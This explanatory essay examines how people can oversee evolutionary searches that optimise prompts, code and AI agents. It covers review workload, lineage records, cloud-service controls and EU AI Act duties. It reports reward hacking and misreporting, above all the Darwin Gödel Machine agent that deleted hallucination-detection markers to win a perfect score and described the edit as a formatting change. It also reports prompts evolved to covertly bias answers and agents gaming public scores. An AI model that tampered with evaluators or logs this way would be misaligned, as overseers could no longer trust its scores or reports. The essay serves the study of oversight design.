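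People may not be able to tell what a prompt does even when they can read it. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) evolved prompts about personas, rituals and writing styles, and rejected any that mentioned the task. On seven benchmarks with Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts averaged 73.2 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for an automatic method that optimises relevant instructions. On three smaller models, they performed roughly as well as the best alternatives. The prompts usually worked poorly on other models and other types of task.

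The evolved prompts' instructions about output format may have mattered more than their irrelevant text. With ordinary prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 47 to 83 percent on grade-school maths, which is surprisingly low for a model of that size and suggests that the evaluator missed some correct answers because of their format. On a science benchmark, prompts made of gibberish plus a few words about the output format did as well as the evolved ones.

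Batorski and colleagues also evolved prompts that made the model choose the first option in a multiple-choice test without telling it to. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option 99.7 percent of the time on the science benchmark, compared with 92.2 percent when told to directly. The prompts emphasized being first, so a suspicious reader might have guessed their purpose, but most readers would probably have to run them to find out.

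Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, give a statistical reason why optimised prompts become unreadable. There are far more strings of tokens than readable sentences, and a score that depends only on the answer doesn't favour the readable ones. Their method, which makes random edits to a single prompt instead of evolving a population, tries to make this sum small:

−log P(answer | prompt) − log P(prompt)

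The first term is small when the prompt makes the desired answer likely, and the second is small when the prompt resembles ordinary text. In tests with a small model, the method produced readable prompts, with slightly lower confidence in the answer. However, a greedy search that started from random tokens still ended with unreadable prompts, even with the second term. That term also measures only fluency, so it wouldn't penalise a well-written prompt about an irrelevant ritual.

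### Readable code and doubtful reasons

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine produce ordinary code, which is an advantage. Novikov and colleagues report that Google preferred the evolved data-centre rule to one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

An engineer can see from the rule's one-line formula that it favours balanced use of a machine's processing power and memory. It also favours emptier machines, since a job that takes a tenth of both resources scores −2.2 and one that takes half of both scores −3. A standard packing rule called best fit does the opposite and fills the machine with the least room to spare. The formula shows what the rule does and how, but not why favouring emptier machines works better in Google's data centres. The evidence that it does comes from the simulator and the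 later measurements.

Longer programs are harder to interpret, even with comments. One comment in the program that found the 48-multiplication method describes a slight increase in the scale of the starting values, but the code below it multiplies that scale by 0.2, perhaps because the comment refers to a change to an earlier version. Another comment describes a penalty that pushes coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The half-number part measures the error in the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient but uses only the smaller error, so 0.5 + 0.3i gets no penalty there, though a second penalty for distance from whole numbers still applies. None of this affected the correctness of the final result, because the evaluator checked it exactly, but someone who read only the comments would misunderstand the program.

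A language model's stated reason for an edit has a similar weakness. In Google's illustration of AlphaEvolve, the model increases the number of blocks in an image classifier from three to six, changes the optimiser and adds weight decay, and explains before the test why each change should help. If accuracy rises, the score applies to the whole edit, so one of the three changes may still have done harm. Selection depends on the score, so it can keep an edit even if the explanation was wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114, for instance, described the edit that defeated its evaluator as a change of format. AIDE² kept a rule against lucky scores, but the rule never affected a choice.

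A short description of a change also leaves out details that matter. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same feature, such as a more precise editing tool, could lead to very different scores. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that when the prompts that had led to breakthroughs were rerun, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new program usually recovered much of the improvement. Many details of a winning program are therefore due to chance, and not every line has a reason behind it.

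If the code is readable, an engineer can test such questions by removing a line and measuring the effect. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may become harder, because repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic".

### Bloat

Evolved programs also tend to accumulate code that does nothing useful, which researchers call bloat. For example, the formula x + y might become (x + y)·1 + (z − z). The result is the same, so scoring programs only on their results doesn't remove the extra terms.

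Useless code can even help a lineage survive, because most random changes to working code do harm, while changes to useless code usually do nothing. In Thompson's search, each child had an average of 2.7 mutated bits. If all 100 cells had mattered, only about 7 percent of children would have had no mutations in a working cell. With 32 working cells, the figure is about 42 percent. Thompson suggests this may be why the circuit used so few cells. His circuit had a fixed size, but a program with no size limit can gain the same protection by adding useless code.

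Programs can also grow when a language model writes the changes. In AlphaEvolve's matrix program, the edited passages grew from 34 lines to 184. Many of the additions may have been useful, but without a penalty for length, the search does not favor removing those that aren't.

There are three common remedies:

- **Parsimony pressure** subtracts a penalty for length from the score. At 0.001 per line, a 20-line program that scores 0.80 ends up with 0.78 and beats a 60-line program that scores 0.82, which ends up with 0.76. At 0.03 per line, a nearly useless one-line program that scores 0.30 would beat both. The penalty also makes safety checks more costly, because they add lines. Using length only to break ties avoids these problems, but exact ties are rare when scores are noisy.
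- **Removing parts one at a time** shows which ones affect the result. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) does this with machine-generated prompts, deleting tokens until no shorter version produces the same output. The method can miss parts with small effects. Several of Thompson's cells seemed useless when he tested them singly, but fixing all of them noticeably lowered the score. It can also mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone changes nothing.
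- **Minimal rewrites** keep the useful idea and discard the rest. People reduced Lion to six statements, and a single added sentence reproduced most of the gain from many evolved prompts. A rewrite is a new design, though, and needs its own test.

Engineers may also be able to stop the search earlier. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* finds that on mathematical problems, a program from the middle of a run often matches or beats the final winner once its numerical settings are tuned. In such cases, an engineer could use the earlier program, which may well be simpler.

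### Is hand design any clearer?

Hand-designed neural networks are opaque too. People choose the layout, but gradient descent sets the weights, and nobody can read a network's behaviour from millions of numbers. AmoebaNet is no more opaque than comparable hand-designed networks, and anyone can inspect its evolved part, which is a diagram of forty choices.

Hand-written prompts run on the same poorly understood models as evolved ones. Webson and Pavlick, cited by Batorski and colleagues, found that models can do well even with irrelevant or misleading prompts. A sensible instruction may therefore work for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

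Engineers also often keep what works before anyone can explain why it works. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary prompt writing depends heavily on trial and error. In 2020, the Google researcher Noam Shazeer tested several variants of a transformer layer, reported that some improved results, and said outright that he offered no explanation. One of those variants is now common in large language models. Even when a hand-made design has a published explanation, someone may have come up with it after seeing the result, and it may be wrong.

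Thompson described one difference that remains. To design a system, people have to divide it into parts they can follow, so at least one person usually understands how the parts fit together. An evolutionary search can finish without anyone having understood the design. This difference is smaller for neural networks than for circuits or programs, because training sets the weights without anyone having to understand them, whether a person or a search designed the network.

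An engineer can also use the reason for a change to decide whether to keep it. If re-ranking raises the score but doesn't move the buried passages up, an engineer can reject it, while selection ordinarily keeps it because the score is higher. A search could require each edit to pass a test of its stated reason, but someone would have to design those tests, and evaluating each candidate would take more work.

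People can narrow both differences through their choice of search space. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) notes that experts usually still design the search space and the evaluation by hand. A search limited to short formulas or named switches produces components about as easy to read as hand-made ones, but it can't find a design like Thompson's, which used 32 cells and no clock to do what many people had thought impossible.

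## What can a human overseer see, check and stop?

Readable code makes a system safer only if someone reads it in time and can act on what they find. In a hand-designed pipeline, people have several chances to check the code and intervene because they carry out most of the steps themselves. An evolutionary search removes some of those chances and moves others to the start and end of the process.

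### From setting the goal to undoing the change

Take the document pipeline again, and suppose that either an engineer or a search adds the re-ranking step.

| Stage | Hand-designed pipeline | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The team decides. The record is a plan or a request, which may be vague. | A person writes the fitness function. The record is exact, but it may omit part of what the team wants. |
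| Proposing a change | An engineer decides, usually for a reason. The record is the new code and perhaps a note. | Random mutation or a language model makes the change. The record is the parent, the new code and sometimes a model's stated reason. |
| Approving it | A colleague decides, if the team reviews changes. The record is a name and comments. | Usually nobody decides, and no record exists. |
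| Testing it | Engineers choose the tests and read some of the failures. The record is the results they keep. | The evaluator scores the candidate and the selection rule acts on the score. The record can cover every candidate. |
| Releasing it | A person decides, knowing what each change was for. | A person usually decides, but may see only the winner and its score. |
| Undoing it | An engineer removes the change. The record explains what it was for. | An engineer returns to an ancestor or removes one part. The record shows what changed. |

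The search keeps a better record of the goal and the tests, but it has no approval stage. Zhang and colleagues write that the evaluator in the Darwin Gödel Machine scored each change "without any human intervention", although their abstract lists human oversight among the safety precautions. Both can be true, because the team monitored performance and code changes but did not approve each change before it was tested. A person monitoring the run this way can stop it, but has to notice a problem first.

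Skipping approval is less risky when a bad candidate can't do much harm. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and little network access, and the team didn't use them for real development work, so a bad change would mostly waste money. Skipping approval would be much harder to defend for an agent with access to a company's live systems.

Undoing a change can be difficult with either method. Suppose a search adds re-ranking at step 6 and shortens the passages at step 9, and the shorter passages help only because of the re-ranking. Removing re-ranking alone leaves the pipeline with badly chosen passages, while returning to the step-5 ancestor also discards every later improvement. An engineer might have noted the connection when making the step-9 change, but a search log would contain only the two changes and their scores, so someone would have to test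 combinations to find it.

How easily a company can remove an evolved component also depends on the type of component. A company can replace a prompt in minutes, but it can't remove an evolved circuit from chips it has already made.

### How many reviewers would it take?

One way to restore approval is to have a person read every candidate before it can become a parent. If a search produces 500 candidates a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reading would take 125 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 16 people.

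Searches vary widely in size, though. The *AlphaEvolve API reference* for Google Cloud's commercial service lists a default of 100 programs per experiment and a maximum of 100,000. The table applies the same 15 minutes to that maximum and to the searches described earlier.

| Search | Candidates | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, main SWE-bench run | 80 | 20 hours |
| AIDE², main run | 99 | 25 hours |
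| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 443 hours |
| AmoebaNet, one run | 20,000 | 5,000 hours |
| AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud, largest experiment | 100,000 | 25,000 hours |

Nobody will spend 25,000 hours reading the output of a search that lasts at most seven days. But the two searches that rewrite agents are small, because each agent is expensive to test. A reviewer paid $100 an hour could have read all 80 changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run for $2,000, about 9 percent of the run's cost.

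Fifteen minutes may be too short for these changes. One change that gave the agent a more precise editing tool also added a 65-line test file. But even at an hour per change, one full-time reviewer could have read everything in the two weeks the run took. Waiting for approval would have slowed the search somewhat, but requiring human approval still looks feasible for current searches over agents.

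For larger searches, an overseer can save time by reading only the winner's lineage, which takes five hours for twenty steps. This shows how the winner came about, but it leaves out what the overseer could learn about the search from the rejected candidates. In the C compiler case, the search discarded a real compiler and kept a table of stored answers. Someone who read only the winner's lineage might never have learned that a better program existed, if the table wasn't descended from it. In AIDE², many rejected agents had beaten the current best on the public score but failed on the private one, which is useful evidence about how easy the public score was to game.

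A random sample of candidates can include rejected ones, but is a poor way to find rare problems. Suppose five of the 500 candidates exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Reading 20 at random, which also takes five hours, gives about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one. A 95 percent chance requires reading about 225, which takes about 56 hours. Reading the 20 highest scorers is much better if exploits produce very high scores, but it may miss all five if their scores look ordinary.

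### How well do people review the code?

These calculations also assume that a reviewer who reads a faulty program will see the fault. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, tested how well people do this. Language models caught more bugs in model-written code than contractors paid to review it did, but the models also reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

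The contractors were reviewing a chat assistant's answers, so engineers who know their own system well may do better. The models in the study are also old. But the result is a reason to doubt that human review alone is a strong safeguard, and to have a model help the reviewers.

False alarms matter because exploits are rare. A reviewer who reads all 500 candidates and wrongly flags 5 percent of those without exploits raises about 25 false alarms and at most five real ones. Someone has to investigate every alarm, and after a few days of mostly false ones, reviewers may start to approve candidates without checking them carefully.

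### What a lineage can expose

Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known case of lineage succeeding as a safeguard. It got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented tool results. Sakana AI's account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits the traceable record of changes with letting the team "quickly catch" such behaviour.

The agent's own code wrote the markers, but a separate program, which the agents couldn't edit, maintained the archive of their code. The removal was therefore visible in the archive even though it had defeated the evaluator. If agents could also rewrite the archive, the lineage would be no more trustworthy than the markers.

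The case was also easy, because Agent 114 was only two modifications away from the starting agent and its perfect score was a good reason to look. At 15 minutes a step, its whole history would take half an hour to read. Neither the company nor the paper reports how long detection took, how many other agents people examined, or whether anyone checked for exploits with less striking scores. So the case is good evidence that people can use a lineage to confirm a suspicion, but weak evidence that they will become suspicious when they should.

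Once someone finds a faulty agent, people can also use the lineage, the record of parents and children, to find every descendant that might have inherited the fault. By the time people identified agent 114, for example, the search had already scored it and could choose it as a parent. Tracing descendants works only if people pause the search or remove the faulty agent, because otherwise the search can keep producing more of them while they investigate.

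The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive excludes broken agents by design, and these were about half of the agents produced on SWE-bench. An agent might have broken because it tampered with something important, so an overseer also needs the full logs, which Zhang and colleagues promised to publish.

Software written by hand can have a lineage too. Most software teams use version control, which stores each change with its author, its date and usually a comment. An evolutionary search can save every variant automatically, while version control can miss variants that an engineer tried but never saved. But an overseer who doesn't understand a hand-made change can usually ask the person who made it.

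### How Google reviews AlphaEvolve's results

Google's engineers mostly checked AlphaEvolve's infrastructure results at the end, when they had one finished component to examine instead of thousands. Human experts checked the evolved chip circuit and the new FlashAttention code, and engineers tested the data-centre rule on workloads that the search had not used.

Some of these components are much easier to review than others. The circuit has to compute the same result as the one it replaces, so engineers can check it against an exact standard with established verification tools. Two versions of FlashAttention should also give matching results, apart from small rounding differences. The data-centre rule has no correct output to compare against, so reading its formula couldn't replace the simulator and the later measurements.

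A final review makes sense for a small component with a narrow role, like this rule. It would be a weaker safeguard for an evolved agent, because reviewers would have to consider everything the agent might do with its tools, and no older version defines the right behaviour.

### Controls in the cloud service

Customers of the AlphaEvolve service have to arrange their own review. To control an experiment, a customer marks the blocks of code that may change, sets a maximum number of programs and a maximum duration, and can stop a running experiment or resume a paused one. An experiment also pauses by itself after a default of two or five hours of inactivity, depending on the region. The service stores every candidate's full source code, scores and parents, along with a short automatic summary of the changes.

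Google Cloud's service creates an entry for a program, a model writes the code, an evaluator tests it, and the program joins the pool for selection. The program states that Google Cloud lists do not include an approval step.

The evaluator runs on the customer's side, so the customer controls the scoring but is also responsible for containing the code. Pausing an experiment stops the service from writing more programs, but it doesn't stop a candidate already running on the customer's machine, so the customer needs a separate way to end it. Google recommends limiting each candidate to 30 minutes. It also recommends a filter that rejects code before it runs if it contains certain commands, such as `eval` and `exec`, which can run text as code.

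Three details of the service could cause trouble for an overseer:

- Google's standard viewer role can't open experiments, and the manual tells customers to grant an editor or administrator role. An auditor who only needs to look may therefore get the power to change things as well.
- A safety filter can silently drop a candidate while a model is writing it. The customer's program then receives an empty response, which is also what it receives when the queue is empty or the experiment is paused. An overseer could easily misread the cause.
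- If a customer didn't choose a model for an experiment created before 30 June 2026, the experiment's settings don't record which model wrote the changes. Newer experiments do store this.

None of these is a serious flaw in a tool for speeding up code, but they would matter more to someone who had to work out, a year later, how a component was produced.

### Letting people do the selecting

In interactive evolution, people choose which candidates survive. Richard Dawkins made the idea famous in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that drew a set of branching, insect-like figures. The user picked one, the program drew mutated copies of it, and the user picked again. Later systems used the same approach, including Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures and could continue from each other's work. It suits goals like beauty, which people recognise easily but can't write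 as a formula.

It also gives people a chance to notice things nobody thought to measure. For example, someone watching a coding agent work could see that it no longer asks before deleting files, and choose a different candidate.

Having a person judge every candidate is slow, and Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey of the field identified user fatigue as the main problem. If a person spends 30 seconds on each of 20 candidates, one generation takes ten minutes and 50 generations take more than eight hours. That is bearable for pictures, but if each candidate is an agent that needs 15 minutes of attention, one generation takes five hours and 50 generations take 250 hours.

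A person could score the programs AlphaEvolve generates, since the customer supplies the scores and the service doesn't require them to be computed automatically. At 15 minutes each, scoring the default 100 programs would take 25 hours, which exceeds the default time limit of 24 hours, although the customer can extend the limit to a week. However, Google designed the service for automatic evaluators and recommends that they give the same program the same score every time, which people are unlikely to do.

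A person can also choose a candidate without understanding it. The user of Dawkins's program saw the figures but not the numbers that generated them. Similarly, a person who compares agents by their answers may never see a dangerous line of code, and may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Selection would then favour whatever impresses the judge, which is another proxy for good performance.

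A more practical arrangement has people make only the final choice. The search could score 500 candidates automatically and return five good ones that differ in speed, cost and caution. People could then review each for an hour and decide the trade-offs themselves, instead of setting weights in advance. The automatic stage can still remove a safer design before anyone sees it, so the rule that picks the five has to preserve variety.

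### What should stay out of the search's reach?

An overseer depends on the evaluator, the archive, the budget and the stop control, none of which the search should be able to change.

A candidate that can alter its evaluator can give itself a good score, which is why the defences discussed earlier run the two separately. If it can alter the archive, it can remove the evidence. If it controls the budget, it can improve its results just by raising it, and a fixed limit no longer guarantees that the run ends. The stop control matters most when the other controls have failed, so it should work even if the candidate's code has crashed or ignores instructions. In practice, a separate program should end the process from outside, without relying on the agent to comply.

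The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly followed this pattern, with an archive that the agents couldn't edit and a strict time limit on each run. The boundary around the evaluator is less clear. Zhang and colleagues' ethics statement describes the scope of self-improvement as the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses", but their description of the method mentions only the agent's own code. The wording may just be loose, but a safety boundary needs to be exact. Otherwise, part of the evaluation can end up in code the agent is able to edit, as the markers in agent 114's code did.

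Developers also face pressure to let agents change more of the system. The team kept the archive and parent selection fixed because of a limited computing budget, and suggested letting agents improve these parts in future. Hyperagents has since made the improvement procedure editable, though people still set the evaluation. If better search rules produce better agents, keeping those rules fixed makes the agents less capable than they could be.

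That drawback seems easier to justify for some parts than for others. Letting a search adjust how it picks parents could waste money or reduce variety, but people could still see the results and end the run. If the search could rewrite the log or the stop control, they would lose their means of doing so, and it is hard to see what improvement would be worth that. Zhang and colleagues raise the similar possibility of an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

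They also ask whether the search could include human oversight as an objective, or whether models trained on human preferences could act as judges. Either would ease the shortage of reviewers. But agents could evolve to raise their oversight score or satisfy the judge without becoming easier to control. An external stop control, by contrast, doesn't depend on the agent's score.

### What EU law will require

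The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and access to credit. The document pipeline that answers staff questions probably wouldn't qualify, but a version that ranked job applicants probably would, whether people or a search had designed it.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the main group was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

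Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. For an evolved component, the hardest item to provide is probably "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". A search log could supply much of the documentation, but people would have to add the rest.

| Annex IV asks for | A search log could supply | People would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The methods and steps of development | The selection rule, the models, the budget and every candidate | Why they used a search, and what they changed between runs |
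| The system's optimisation target | The exact fitness function | How that measure relates to the intended use |
| The key design choices and their rationale | The alternatives, with their scores | Why the winning design works, as far as anyone knows |
| Test logs and reports, dated and signed | Scores, dates and test versions | Held-out tests and a responsible person's signature |

A provider could partly justify a design found by search by showing that it scored higher than 499 alternatives. That is more evidence than many engineers could provide for a choice made by hand, but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept it as the whole explanation. The provider would have a stronger case if it also removed the main parts of the design one at a time and documented what each contributed.

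Article 14 requires the system's design to let the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

All of this applies while the system is in use. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve changes during the search that designed the system, and the Act generally excludes research and development before a product reaches the market. So a company could run a search that nobody watched and still comply, as long as people could oversee the finished system and the company could document how it was made.

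The rules apply differently if the search continues after release. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider specified and assessed them at the start. That exemption could cover a search that adjusts a few numbers within fixed limits. It would be much harder to use for an agent that rewrites its own code, because nobody can list its future changes beforehand.

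### What can outsiders see?

Regulators, customers and independent researchers usually see much less than the developer's own staff. Reviews of Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, give some idea of the difference. The reviews concern the use of AI in AI research generally rather than evolutionary search, but an outsider would face similar problems with a private search.

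Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on the risks of automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, and partly because METR had previously found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

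Readers of the public report couldn't check much of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic, but the public had only summaries.

METR later published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The public has to rely on METR's judgement in reviews like these, and METR depends on the access Anthropic chooses to give. The reviews are still much better than a company's unsupported word, because METR has seen some evidence that the public can't see and is free to disagree with the company, as it did in May.

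Sakana published its CUDA kernels, which let outsiders find a flaw that its own team had missed. A developer that can't publish its candidates could give an auditor the evaluator's code and the full search log in confidence. The auditor could then rerun the winning candidate on new tests and search the rejected ones for exploits that the developer had missed.
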